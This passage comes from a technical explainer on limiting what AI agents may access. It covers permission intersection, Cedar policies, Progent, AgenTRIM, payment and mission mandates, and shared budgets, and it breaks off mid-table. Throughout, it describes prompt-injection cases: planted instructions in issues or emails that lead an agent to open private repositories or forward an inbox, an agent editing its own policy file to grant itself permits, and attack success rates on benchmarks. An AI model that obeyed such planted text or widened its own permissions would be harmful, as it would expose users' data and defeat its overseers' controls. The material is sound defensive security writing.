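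Jones and colleagues also describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Cancelling the user's original token therefore doesn't automatically cancel the agent's, which is the 9:30 problem again. In the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) adds that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent agents and other delegated actors across different kinds of token.

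### Red Hat's demonstration with documents

Red Hat, a software company, has built a small working example with Kagenti, an open-source project for running agents. A policy engine computes the intersection of the user's departments and the agent's departments. The agents carry no tokens and check no permissions, so their developers don't have to write any security code.

The demonstration has five documents, one for each of four departments and one public. Bob belongs to Finance and Admin, so he can open three of them. He asks summarizer-tech, an agent that covers Finance and Engineering. The overlap is Finance alone, so through the agent Bob can reach only the financial report and the public document. Another agent covers every department, but it can't show Bob the personnel guidelines because he has no access to them. The policy engine refuses any request not made by or for a user.

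The demonstration computes only U ∩ A, which can leave an agent with more access than its task needs. In the demonstration's data, the user Alice belongs to Engineering and Finance, the same two departments that summarizer-tech covers, so the intersection removes nothing when she delegates to it. If she asks for a summary of the financial report, the agent can also open the engineering roadmap, just as the GitHub agent could open private repositories while reading public issues.

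Passing work to another agent narrows access further. If summarizer-tech, working on Alice's behalf, asks reviewer-ops for a second opinion, the request can reach only what all three have access to. Reviewer-ops covers Engineering and Admin, so the overlap is Engineering.

Red Hat says that its tokens follow the pattern of RFC 8693, but they name the agent in "sub" and the user in "act", while the standard names the user in "sub". Both identities are easy to find when there is one agent, but with two, Alice appears only as an earlier actor nested inside "act". RFC 8693 requires services to ignore earlier actors when deciding access. Red Hat's policy engine reads every level, so the demonstration works, but an outside service that followed the standard would ignore Alice and leave U out of the formula. One way to avoid this is to compute the overlap at each exchange and write the result into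 the new token's scopes, which every service will check.

ATH Protocol, a project that defines a way for services to authorise agents, puts the overlap into the token. Its server intersects the permissions that the service's operator approved for the agent, those the user consented to, and those the agent requested, and it issues no token if no permission is in all three. The requested set can't replace a mandate because the agent chooses it, and an agent influenced by planted text could request everything the other two sets allow.

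### How Cloudflare's model computes all four sets

Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model* (August 2026), a design from the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare, includes a counterpart to each of the four sets. Four of its components control the agent while it works:

- The Agent Identity Broker issues credentials for a single task.
- The Task-Scoped Access Engine decides which actions the task allows.
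- The Mediation Layer enforces those decisions, both in the software that runs the agent's tools and on the network.
- The Trust Ratchet can remove permissions during a task but never add them.

An activity log records what happens. A review process uses the log to suggest changes to the rules for future tasks, and a person decides whether to accept the changes.

Someone first writes a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the Access Engine intersects the template (M) with the authority of whoever started the task (U) and of the agent's service (A). It then applies the policies of the resource owners and the organisation (C). Silverlock calls the result the task's "capability ceiling", which is E in the formula, not C.

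Silverlock's example is a finance agent that a scheduler starts each night to compare a payment processor's report with two ledgers. The Access Engine computes a set that lasts ten minutes and contains the processor's report, the two ledgers, one operation for contacting the processor's support staff, and one fixed form of message to the finance team's channel. The model gets no general way to send messages or connect to websites. No user is present at that hour, and Red Hat's rule would refuse a request with no user attached. Silverlock's model lets a system start the task on a person's standing authority, so U is still defined.

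The Identity Broker then issues a credential that expires no later than the task does. The credential works only with a key held by the software that runs the agent, so someone who copies it can't use it without the key. For each action, the software fixes the complete request, including the resource and the recipient, before the Access Engine checks it. The software then carries out exactly that request. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a harmless message and change the recipient before sending it.

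The model computes the overlap at dispatch and checks each call against the result. When the agent needs a new credential, the system validates the original limits again but can't extend the task's maximum lifetime. Silverlock doesn't specify that each call looks up the user's current rights, so if a user lost access midway, the agent might still act on their behalf for the rest of the task. In the finance example, that would be less than ten minutes. The proposal is a reference design without performance measurements, and it comes from a company that sells the kind of network and computing platform it calls for.

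### The same rule in AWS, and its exceptions

Permission intersection is older than AI agents. AWS applies it to employees and ordinary programs. An administrator grants permissions by attaching a policy to a user or to a role (an identity that people and programs can take on temporarily). The administrator can also attach a permissions boundary, which sets a maximum but grants no permissions itself.

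AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user called Shirley, whose boundary allows three services, for storage, monitoring and computing. Her only policy allows her to create users. Creating users is outside the boundary, so the intersection is empty and she can do nothing. If the account belongs to an organisation with its own limiting policy, AWS permits an action only when that policy, the boundary and the user's own policy all allow it.

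A session policy comes closest to a mandate. A program supplies one when it temporarily assumes a role, and the policy limits what that session can do without changing the role. The role's policy is A, the session policy is M, and the boundary and the organisation's policy together make up C. AWS has no separate U unless the role belongs to the user the agent is working for.

Boundaries can also limit people who hand out access. In another AWS example, an administrator lets a colleague, Zhang, create users, but only with a particular boundary. When Zhang forgets to set it, AWS refuses to create the user. Zhang also can't edit or remove the boundary. If he could, it wouldn't limit the access he hands out. But he can create a user with access to storage that he can't reach himself, because the boundary sets a fixed maximum that doesn't depend on his own permissions.

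The containment proof can fail in AWS because permissions may also come from a resource-based policy, which an administrator attaches to a resource to say who may use it. When such a policy names a particular session in the same account, AWS adds its permissions after computing the intersection. If I is the role's policy, B the boundary, S the session policy and R the permissions from the resource, then

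E = (I ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ R,

where ∪ combines everything in either set. A permission in R enters E even if B and S both omit it, so E is no longer contained in either.

If the resource's policy grants the permission to the role, the boundary and the session policy still limit it. If the policy grants it to the role session or an individual user, leaving the permission out of the boundary doesn't block it. Agents with temporary AWS credentials often act through role sessions, so this exception can apply to them.

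An explicit refusal works differently, because in AWS it overrides permission from any source. Zhang's example continues with a new user called Nikhil, whose boundary explicitly forbids access to a storage area for logs. He can't write there even if the storage area's own policy allows it. His boundary doesn't mention the service that stores passwords and keys, so he can read one of those secrets if its own policy lets him.

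An administrator can therefore close the gap by writing explicit refusals into the boundary for anything an agent must never reach. The organisation's limiting policy closes it more broadly, since it applies to permissions from resource-based policies as well as to those from users' and roles' own policies. If O is what that policy allows, the formula becomes

E = ((I ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ R) ∩ O,

and E is contained in O again, whatever anyone adds to R.

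## How does a policy engine decide whether an agent may act?

AWS applies the limits in these formulas with a policy engine, and the same kind of engine can control an agent's access to its tools. AWS has offered one for agents since March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts each request from an agent to a tool and checks it against the customer's rules before letting it through. The rules are in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. Customers can write them directly or describe them in ordinary language.

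### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks the coding assistant to summarise the open issues in a public repository. A well-built system handles the agent's first call like this:

1. The model writes a call to the tool `list_issues`, with the repository's name as an argument.
2. The enforcement point intercepts the call before it reaches the tool server. It fixes the complete request, including the arguments, and adds facts that the model doesn't control, such as who the user is, which task is running and whether the repository is private.
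3. The policy engine compares the request with the rules. It returns allow or deny, along with the rules that settled the answer.
4. If the answer is allow, the enforcement point sends the fixed request to the tool server. If the answer is deny, the agent gets an error. Some systems have a third answer, "ask", which holds the request until a person decides.
5. The enforcement point logs the request, the answer and the rules behind it.

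The request can't change after step 2, so the tool server receives the call that the engine checked. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a research system for controlling agents' tool calls, does this by treating a policy as a function. If the rules allow a call, the function returns it unchanged. Otherwise it returns a substitute, such as an error message.

The policy engine only returns a decision and does not enforce it. Cedar's documentation describes an application that calls the engine to check whether a request is authorised, then performs the operation or returns an error. A program that skipped the check or disregarded the result could still perform the operation.

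Cedar returns only allow or deny, so a system that needs to ask a person has to do so outside Cedar. In Progent, each rule can specify whether a refusal ends the run, leaves the decision to the user or returns an error. By default, the agent gets a message that explains the refusal and suggests trying other tools or arguments. This lets the agent finish its task but also encourages it to look for another route, so the rules have to cover those routes too.

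### A policy for the GitHub assistant

This short Cedar policy lets the assistant read issues in one public repository and bars it from writing to any private one:

```
// Rule 1
permit (
    principal == Agent::"coding-assistant",
    action in [Action::"list_issues", Action::"issue_read"],
    resource == Repo::"ana/website"
);

// Rule 2
forbid (
    principal == Agent::"coding-assistant",
    action in Action::"writing_tools",
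    resource
) when { resource.private };
```

The "principal" is whoever makes the request. "Writing_tools" is a group that contains the 16 tools that can change something.

In the first request, the assistant calls `list_issues` on `ana/website`. Rule 1 matches and rule 2 does not, so Cedar allows the request and reports rule 1 as the reason.

In the second request, the assistant has read an instruction planted in one of the issues and calls `get_file_contents` on the private repository `ana/finances`. Rule 1 covers neither that tool nor that repository. Rule 2 doesn't match either, because reading a file isn't writing. Cedar still denies the request because it denies anything that no permit rule matches.

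Cedar's documentation calls a denial an implicit deny when no rule permits the request. A denial that comes from a forbid rule is an explicit deny. Logs can record which kind occurred, because Cedar returns an empty list of deciding rules for an implicit deny and names the forbid rule for an explicit one.

### How permits add up

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does, as AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains. Let P₁ to Pₙ be the sets of requests that the permit rules match, and F₁ to Fₖ the sets that the forbid rules match. The engine then allows

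(P₁ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ) − (F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₖ),

where the minus sign removes everything in the second set from the first. Adding a permit can enlarge the result but never shrink it, and adding a forbid can shrink the result but never enlarge it. The order of the rules makes no difference, a property that AWS has proved for Cedar using automated reasoning.

Grants therefore combine by union. In the table below, the team that runs the assistant adds one permit at a time and deletes none, while rule 2 stays in force. As before, the assistant has 40 tools and its user has 50 repositories, 48 of them private, so the counts are rough upper estimates.

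| Reason for the new permit | What it covers | Pairs it covers | Pairs the engine now allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise issues | 2 reading tools, 1 public repository | 2 | 2 |
| Fix a failing build | 40 tools, the same repository | 40 | 40 |
| Search for related code | 24 reading tools, 50 repositories | 1,200 | 1,216 |
| Stop the remaining refusals | 40 tools, 50 repositories | 2,000 | 1,232 |

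The engine applies the policy correctly in every row. Default deny blocks only what nobody has permitted yet, so it doesn't prevent the growth. An engine without a separate ceiling will enforce the current policy, including any creep.

Union also makes permissions harder to remove, because someone must find every permit that covers them. Once the fourth permit is in place, the team could delete the first three and the assistant would still have 1,232 pairs.

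Open Policy Agent, another widely used engine, has its own policy language, Rego. Several Rego rules named "allow" combine in the same way, but a refusal overrides them only if the author writes the policy to do so.

### Using forbid rules as limits

Rule 2 holds the fourth row to 1,232 pairs, as the organisation's ceiling did in the earlier example. But a list of forbidden actions leaves out whatever its author failed to think of. A forbid rule can also be written the other way round, so that it blocks everything outside a stated limit:

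```
// Rule 3
forbid (
    principal == Agent::"coding-assistant",
    action,
    resource
) unless {
    context has task &&
    context.task.repos.contains(resource) &&
    context.task.tools.contains(context.tool)
};
```

Here the enforcement point supplies the "context", which includes the tool's name and a record of the current task. If the record lists two reading tools and one repository, the assistant can use only two tool-repository pairs, even with all four permits in place.

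In terms of sets, rule 3 removes every request outside the mandate M, and removing everything outside M is the same as intersecting with M. If similar rules express the user's rights U and the organisation's ceiling C, the engine allows

(P₁ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ) ∩ U ∩ M ∩ C.

Together, the permits correspond to the agent's grants A, so this is the intersection from the previous section, and new permits can't widen the other three limits.

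If a request arrives without a task record, the test `context has task` fails and the forbid rule blocks the request. Without the test, the rule would try to read the missing record and produce an error. Cedar skips rules that produce errors, so the broad permits would let the call through. The engine's diagnostics would name the failed rule, but the agent would already have acted.

Rule 3 is durable only if the organisation controls who can change it. If the people who add permits can also delete forbid rules, they may do both under deadline pressure. The organisation has a firm limit on permissions when someone else owns the limiting rules, as with Zhang's boundary in AWS, which he can't edit.

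### Progent: automatic narrowing and approval for widening

Nobody can write rule 3's task record by hand for every request. Shi and colleagues have a language model write a policy from the user's request and revise it as the agent works, while ordinary software enforces the policy.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to require summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting Slack messages to that name.

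A solver checks whether each proposed policy would allow any call that the current one blocks. If it would, the change needs approval, as the extra tools did. Otherwise, Progent applies the change automatically, as it does with the restriction on Slack messages. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. Even if the model follows it and proposes adding the tool for sending email, the solver classifies this as widening the policy, and the approver can refuse.

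Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of calls open to the agent can only shrink between approvals. The guarantee doesn't separate good expansions of that set from bad ones. Alice's list and the planted instruction both arrived by email and led to a request for more tools, so the approver has to tell them apart.

Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. AgentDojo is a benchmark that uses planted text to try to divert an agent from tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

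Both results come from runs in which the system approved every widening automatically, to imitate a careless user. Monotonic confinement contributed nothing to them, because no one refused a request. The low rates show that GPT-4o wrote fairly good policies. In AgentDojo, a policy written from the user's request alone and never updated reduced attack success to 2.5%.

Refusing every widening reduced it below 1.0%, though agents also completed fewer tasks. Manual approval reduced it to zero, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, so this is closer to a best case than a measurement of ordinary users. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so a reviewer would at least have few decisions to make.

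*Progent* reports that task completion is maintained, but shows the results in a chart without stating the figures. It gives no figures for added time or cost, although its design uses a language model to write the first policy and to consider updates after tool calls. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that planted text could lead an update to relax the limits. The solver prevents this only if the approver refuses bad changes. When Shi and colleagues tested planted text aimed at the policy writer, with every widening of the policy approved, attack success rose only slightly.

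Progent also supports generic policies, which an organisation writes by hand and which stay in force across tasks. In the procedure Shi and colleagues give, Progent checks the generic policy first and applies any rule that matches. If none matches, it applies the task's policy, which can allow a call that no generic rule covers. The procedure therefore doesn't support their claim that the agent can never do more than the generic policy allows. The generic policy's forbid rules limit what the task's policy can allow, but its allow rules are added to the task's permissions by union.

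### AgenTRIM: different tools at each step

Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, change the agent's tools from step to step. Before deployment, their system reads the agent's code and runs it to find out which tools it really has. It then labels each tool as low risk if it only reads or high risk if it changes something. During a task, the available tools depend on what the agent proposes:

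- If it proposes only low-risk tools, it can use all the low-risk tools.
- If it proposes only high-risk tools, it can use just those.
- If it proposes both kinds, it can use only low-risk tools for now, and the high-risk calls wait for a later step.

A language model then judges each high-risk call. It receives only a short summary of the task and progress so far, not the agent's reasoning. When the agent proposes only high-risk tools, the filter makes all of them available, so only the judge can stop a harmful call at that step. In an ablation test, attacks succeeded more often without the judge.

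On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgenTRIM reduced the attack success rate from 24.3% to 2.3%. Task completion also rose, probably in part because the progress summaries stopped agents from calling the same tool repeatedly. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, task completion without attacks fell from 67.4% to 66.0%.

| System and setting | Benchmark | Attack success | Task completion | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
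| Progent, first policy only | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 2.5% | Described as maintained | No figure |
| Progent, all widening approved | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | Described as maintained | No figure |
| Progent, all widening approved | ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | Described as maintained | No figure |
| AgenTRIM | AgentDojo | 24.3% → 2.3% | 71.1% → 77.1% without attacks; 60.4% → 69.2% under attack | About 1.85 times the time, twice the cost |

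The table doesn't show which system is safer, because the two teams started from very different attack success rates on the same benchmark with the same model, and Shi and colleagues excluded two of the benchmark's attack tasks. The model, GPT-4o, is also old. Against Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it, so a policy engine may prevent fewer attacks in absolute terms when the model resists more of them on its own.

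AgenTRIM's protection depends heavily on how tools are labelled for risk. In the Slack tasks, attacks still succeeded 12.7% of the time, mostly through one instruction to visit a particular website. Visiting a website counts as reading, so the tool was labelled low risk and the judge never reviewed the call. An organisation can label such tools high risk, but labelling every tool that way substantially reduced task completion.

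### Putting a model in the decision

Progent uses a model to write rules but not to apply them, whereas other designs let a model influence the decision itself. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's plan for controlling what its employees and their agents can access. Written rules enforce a baseline, called the floor. Above it, an AI system considers the person, the data and recent behaviour, then allows, denies or challenges the request. The paper calls this upper layer the ceiling, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on grants.

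In a challenge, the system requires more evidence. The user may have to explain the request, touch a security key or get approval from the data's owner. If the evidence suggests an attack, the system can contain the user by withdrawing some or all access.

In the paper's example, an agent called SalesGenie is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a highly sensitive planning document. Google's older system checks access to whole applications, so it allows the request. The newer system finds that the user who prompted the agent works on financial services accounts in one region, and that usually only the strategy and finance teams open the document. It asks the user to confirm that they intended the request and to get approval from the team that owns the data. When the user fails these challenges and a slower investigation finds further suspicious activity, the system contains the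 user.

Valente and Zalewski argue that static rules can't keep up with who is working on what in a large organisation, especially when agents request data faster than people can review it. A model can also detect patterns across requests, such as someone opening far more files than their colleagues. Valente and Zalewski's own example, however, depends on a written rule that highly confidential data requires a matching work assignment. AI helps classify the document and track assignments, but a deterministic engine with the same facts could refuse the request.

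The argument for a deterministic engine is that people can test and audit it separately from the agent. AWS argues that the model can't circumvent a checkpoint outside both the model and the application. If a model makes the access decisions, it may give different answers to similar requests, and an attacker may be able to influence it with planted text. Valente and Zalewski accept part of this argument and keep the written rules because a fully dynamic system is hard to verify.

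Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for agents and found that 12 enforced their policies deterministically. None came with a proof that its enforcement code was correct. "Deterministic" also describes only how a system applies its rules, so Progent counts as deterministic even though a model writes its policies and may write bad ones.

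Written rules and a model can safely be combined if the model can only take permissions away. If the rules allow the set S and the model approves the set D, the agent gets S ∩ D. A mistaken refusal then delays the work, and a mistaken approval gives the agent nothing outside S. Silverlock's Trust Ratchet works this way. Valente and Zalewski's Beyond Zero is less strict. They want access to grow as well as shrink as a person's work changes, and they expect the model eventually to waive some security checks that it classifies as unnecessary.

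AWS's engine can also use a model's judgement. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes rules that compare a classifier's score, between 0 and 1, with a threshold. The comparison is deterministic, but the score is the classifier's estimate.

There is little evidence yet on how well Beyond Zero works. The paper reports no measurements, and Google says only that early internal deployments have improved its detection of access abuse and its protection of intellectual property. The published results for Progent and AgenTRIM come only from benchmarks.

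### What the guarantee depends on

Like the intersection rule, a deterministic engine provides a guarantee only for routes that pass through an enforcement point. AWS's engine checks only the traffic that goes through its gateway. When Progent runs as a separate proxy, it can't check tools built into the agent, though developers can close this gap by adding Progent to the agent's own code. Unreviewed tools cause the same problem. AWS warns that some organisations list approved tools in a document but don't enforce the list, so agents can find and use others.

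The guarantee also requires that neither the agent nor anything it reads can change the policy. A coding agent that can edit the file containing its rules could give itself a new permit, and a planted instruction could lead it to do so. The engine would then correctly allow the next call, because the edited policy permits it. Progent, however, lets untrusted text influence proposed policy changes, so it needs the solver and an approver.

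The facts the rules rely on need the same protection. If the agent could write its own task record, rule 3 would limit nothing, and if it could mark a private repository as public, rule 2 would stop protecting that repository.

A policy engine enforces the rules that people or models have written, even if those rules are wrong. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes the work of defining a complete policy as the main drawback of this approach, and warns that errors can leave openings for attackers or block legitimate work.

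## How do mandates limit a task and the agents it is passed to?

A grant covers what an agent may do in general, whereas a mandate covers only what a person asked for this time. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an organisation that caps an agent's spending at $500 per transaction. If a user tells the agent to "pay $100", it should not pay $499, even though the cap allows it.

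The task record in the Cedar example was a simple mandate that listed tools and repositories. Mandates for purchases and longer projects also need amounts, recipients, dates and rules for passing work to other agents.

### When a valid grant outlives its purpose

Suppose a manager asks an agent on Monday to buy 20 laptops for a new team. The supplier has none in stock, so the agent waits. On Wednesday the company cancels the team. On Friday the laptops come back into stock and the agent orders them.

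The order is still in U, A and C because the manager may still buy equipment, the agent's grant still covers purchases, and the price is below the company's limit. Only the mandate M could exclude it. The company could have stopped the order by withdrawing the agent's grant on Wednesday, but that would have stopped all the agent's other purchases too, whereas revoking a mandate ends only one task.

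Someone still has to revoke the mandate, or it has to expire before Friday. The agent's software can't detect that the team no longer exists unless a person or another system reports it.

### The parts of a payment mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets merchants and payment companies check that a person authorised an agent's purchase. It uses two kinds of mandate. A closed mandate covers one specific payment and names the payee, amount, payment method and the checkout it belongs to. An open mandate sets limits for a payment the agent will choose later, when the user may be away.

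AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limits an open mandate can contain, including these:

| Constraint | What it limits | Needs a record of earlier payments? |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed payees | Which merchants the agent may pay | No |
| Amount range | The size of a single payment | No |
| Execution date | When the payment may take place | No |
| Agent recurrence | How often the agent may pay, and how many times | Yes |
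| Budget | The total across all payments | Yes |

In the documentation's worked example, an open mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to one merchant and expires after an hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent closes it with a card payment of $199. The agent is free to decide anything the open mandate doesn't restrict. This one doesn't restrict the payment method, so the agent could have chosen another card.

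The documentation defines the amount range in whole cents, but its short example of that constraint gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. Software that treated one unit as the other would set a limit 100 times too high or too low.

In AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent drafts the mandate's content and the user approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen whose software the agent does not control. That software, or the company behind it, then signs the mandate with a key the agent can't use. An open mandate also names a key belonging to the agent, which the agent later uses to sign the closed version, so a thief who copied the open mandate without that key could not close it.

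The party that verifies the payment receives both versions. It checks the signatures, confirms that the agent has not changed any value the user fixed, and tests the closed mandate against each constraint. If it doesn't recognise a constraint, it must treat the test as failed, because otherwise a new kind of limit would have no effect at any company with older software.

The verifier then returns a signed receipt, and the agent is supposed to narrow or retire the open mandate accordingly. A compromised agent could skip that step, so limits on reuse depend on the verifier's record of past payments.

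### One approval for every later token

A payment mandate suits a purchase, but a longer task may need many tokens over several weeks. McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, proposes a mandate for such tasks, called a mission. In the draft's main example, an agent has to reconcile a company's third-quarter invoices and post adjustments under $500:

1. The agent's software sends the authorisation server a description of the task, with its goal, resources and expiry date.
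2. The server works out the permissions the task needs. Here they are reading invoices issued between 1 July and 30 September, and writing journal entries of up to $500 each.
3. A person reviews those permissions and approves them. The server records the mission and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the approved set.
4. Each token issued for the mission carries the hash and some or all of the approved permissions.
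5. Before issuing or renewing a token, the server checks that the mission is still active.

The person has to approve the permissions in step 2, and a screen that showed only the goal would break the draft's rules. Even in this example, the goal and the permissions differ slightly, since the goal is worded "under $500" while the limit appears to allow exactly $500. With a vaguer goal the difference could be much larger, because each server determines how to turn a goal into permissions.

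Every later token must pass a subset test. It can't cover a resource or action outside the approved set, and it must keep every constraint at least as strict as before. If the agent asks only for read access, the server can issue a token without write permission, but the token must keep the July-to-September limit. A token that fails the test requires a new approval.

When someone revokes the mission, the server immediately stops issuing tokens. Tokens already issued keep working until they expire, five minutes after issue in the example, unless the service checks the mission's current state with the server.

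Finishing the work does not end the mission. The description may list success criteria, such as "All Q3 invoices reconciled", but the draft forbids using them to control access. In the example, the mission begins on 15 October and expires on 31 December. If the agent finishes in a week, it will keep its authority for more than two months after the work is done, unless someone revokes it. That authority covers only one company's invoices and journal entries.

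The draft also relies on the services that receive the tokens, or on a separate enforcement layer, to check individual actions. A service that understands the permissions must refuse a request if it can't enforce one of the constraints. An older service that reads only OAuth scopes would not enforce the $500 limit.

### Proposals, not standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards, including OAuth, but anyone can submit a draft to it. McGuinness's mission draft is one person's proposal. Its first version, numbered 00, is dated July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027. The "Standards Track" label refers to the draft's intended status.

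In a similar proposal, *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026), an agent states what it intends to do, a "Mission Authority" approves it, and every later authorisation depends on that approval. The April version was due to expire on 4 October 2026. A third individual draft, on shared budgets, reached version 06 on 9 September. An organisation that builds on any of these drafts now might have to change its software when the draft changes or lapses.

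### Passing a mandate down a chain

An agent that hands part of its task to another agent should pass on a mandate no broader than its own, a principle called attenuation. McGuinness applies it to each permission separately. In the invoice example, the agent may pass on the permission to read invoices, through at most two levels of AI agents. It can't pass on the permission to write journal entries, because a permission without delegation terms stays with the agent that received it. A sub-agent can therefore help find discrepancies but can't post a correction.

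Money is harder to attenuate than access. Suppose that at 9:00 on Monday a user gives a travel agent a mandate to spend up to $500 within 24 hours. At 15:00 it creates two child mandates:

| Mandate | Limit | Expires | Within the parent's limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent (travel agent) | $500 | Tuesday 9:00 | |
| Child 1 (flight agent) | $400 | Monday 21:00 | Yes |
| Child 2 (hotel agent) | $300 | Tuesday 9:00 | Yes |

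Each mandate must expire at a fixed time. If the hotel agent received a new 24-hour mandate at 15:00, that mandate would expire six hours after its parent.

Both children pass the subset test, but together they can spend $700. If the travel agent gave each child the full $500, *n* children could spend *n* × $500, and each mandate would still be within the parent's limits.

The test works for access because using a permission doesn't use it up. If the sets of permissions X₁ and X₂ are both contained in the parent's set P, then

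X₁ ∪ X₂ ⊆ P,

so two agents together can't reach anything that P excludes. Amounts add up instead. From s₁ ≤ B and s₂ ≤ B it follows only that s₁ + s₂ ≤ 2B, where B is the parent's budget and s₁ and s₂ are what the children spend.

One remedy is to divide the budget when delegating, for example $300 for the flight and $200 for the hotel. The issuer must record these shares so that a third child agent can't receive money already given out. Any child that can pay more than once also needs a running total of its spending. Fixed shares can leave money unused. If the flight costs $180, the hotel agent can't use the remaining $120.

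The other remedy is a shared account that every payment must pass through:

| Request | Already spent or reserved | Total if allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight agent, $400 | $0 | $400 | Allowed |
| Hotel agent, $300 | $400 | $700 | Refused |
| Hotel agent, $100 | $400 | $500 | Allowed |

The system has to check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step. If two copies of the checking software read the account at the same moment, both could find a total of $0 and approve the first two requests. Schrock (2026) therefore argues in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* that a signed token can't enforce a shared budget by itself. The draft's August version, *EP Bounded Capabilities* (Schrock, 2026), describes a signed limit without a shared record as merely "replayable budget metadata".

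If the flight agent's payment times out, the record may not show whether the airline charged the $400. Releasing the reserved money could allow overspending, while keeping it reserved could needlessly block the hotel booking. Schrock wants systems to distinguish an action that never took effect from one whose outcome is unknown.

Existing designs differ in how much of this they cover. AP2 has a budget constraint and notes that enforcing it requires a running total. McGuinness's mission draft leaves a total budget to an experimental companion draft. The mission draft's $500 limit applies to each journal entry, so an agent could post 100 entries of $500, or $50,000 in total, without exceeding it. The draft can cap the number of times the server issues tokens, but an agent may use one token for many actions. Ardur's *Mission Declaration v0.1*, a specification from a small project, puts the shared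 budget in a separate signed document because the delegation tokens it uses don't carry one.

### Limits from a template

All these mechanisms depend on someone having already turned a request into precise limits. An organisation can do this in advance by writing a template for each common task, as in Silverlock's nightly finance check. Someone can inspect a template before any agent uses it, but an error in it will affect every task of that kind. Surapani and colleagues describe this as giving up flexibility for limits that are easier to verify.

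Capability creep can also occur in templates. If people keep adding permissions to a "coding work" template to cover unusual jobs, every routine job gets them too.

Another option is to propose limits for each task in readable form and let the user approve, narrow or reject them. This handles unusual requests but takes the user's attention every time. Surapani and colleagues say that none of these methods yet has formal guarantees. They also warn that it is circular for the model that needs authorisation to write its own limits, as GPT-4o did in the Progent tests.

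### Limits from the user's own words

Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, avoids this circularity by having each service work out the limits itself. In one example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the request text, and the agent sends it to both banks.

A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary software then extracts the part that determines the transfer. The recipient must be Citi, the balance must exceed $1,000, and the amount must equal the balance divided by four. Sharma and colleagues call this a natural-language slice.

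Chase still needs the balance and can't rely on the agent to report it, so Citi returns the figure, say $1,200, in a signed envelope that also records which request produced it. Chase checks the signature, calculates $1,200 ÷ 4 = $300, and accepts a transfer of $300 to Citi. If the agent asks to send $301, or to send $300 to anyone else, Chase asks the user to confirm.

This is much narrower than an OAuth scope, which would allow transfers of any size to anyone. The user also didn't have to know the amount in advance, which a fixed limit would have required.

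The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, Slack, office work, travel and shopping, most adapted from AgentDojo. They also made 634 calls that no task justified, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. GPT-4.1 translated the requests in the main tests.

| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Unjustified calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
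| Rewritten to be precise | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Blocked" here means the service asked the user. The tests don't measure how often a user would then have approved a bad transfer.

The perfect score for legitimate tasks depends on the researchers' rewriting of the tasks. One task was originally to update the user's rent payment, and they added which payment to change and the new amount, 1,200. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that the user's request has only one meaning.

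The PAuth paper suggests that, in practice, the agent could fill in missing details and highlight them for the user to confirm. But if the user asks for a report to be emailed to the third address in a contacts file, an agent controlled by an attacker could insert the attacker's address instead. If the user signed the text without noticing, the services would enforce the wrong instruction. PAuth's guarantee therefore assumes that users review each request carefully.

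PAuth also requires a language model at every participating service, or a trusted proxy run by the organisation. Translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model. The services see the user's whole request, including parts that concern other companies. PAuth doesn't stop an agent from replaying an approved call in another session. Sharma and colleagues leave each service to prevent this.

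### Limits from a classifier

A classifier can predict which permissions a task needs from its description. In September 2026, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tested this approach with a role ceiling for each department. The system grants only the permissions that the classifier predicts and the ceiling allows. A third layer removes risky combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests, unless company policy allows the department to combine them.

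The dataset has 600 invented requests from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs. The classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small language model RoBERTa-large, was trained on 500 requests and tested on the other 100. The paper compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, and with a simple method based on word frequencies.

| Classifier | Tasks given an unneeded permission | Tasks denied a needed one | Precision |
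|---|---|---|---|
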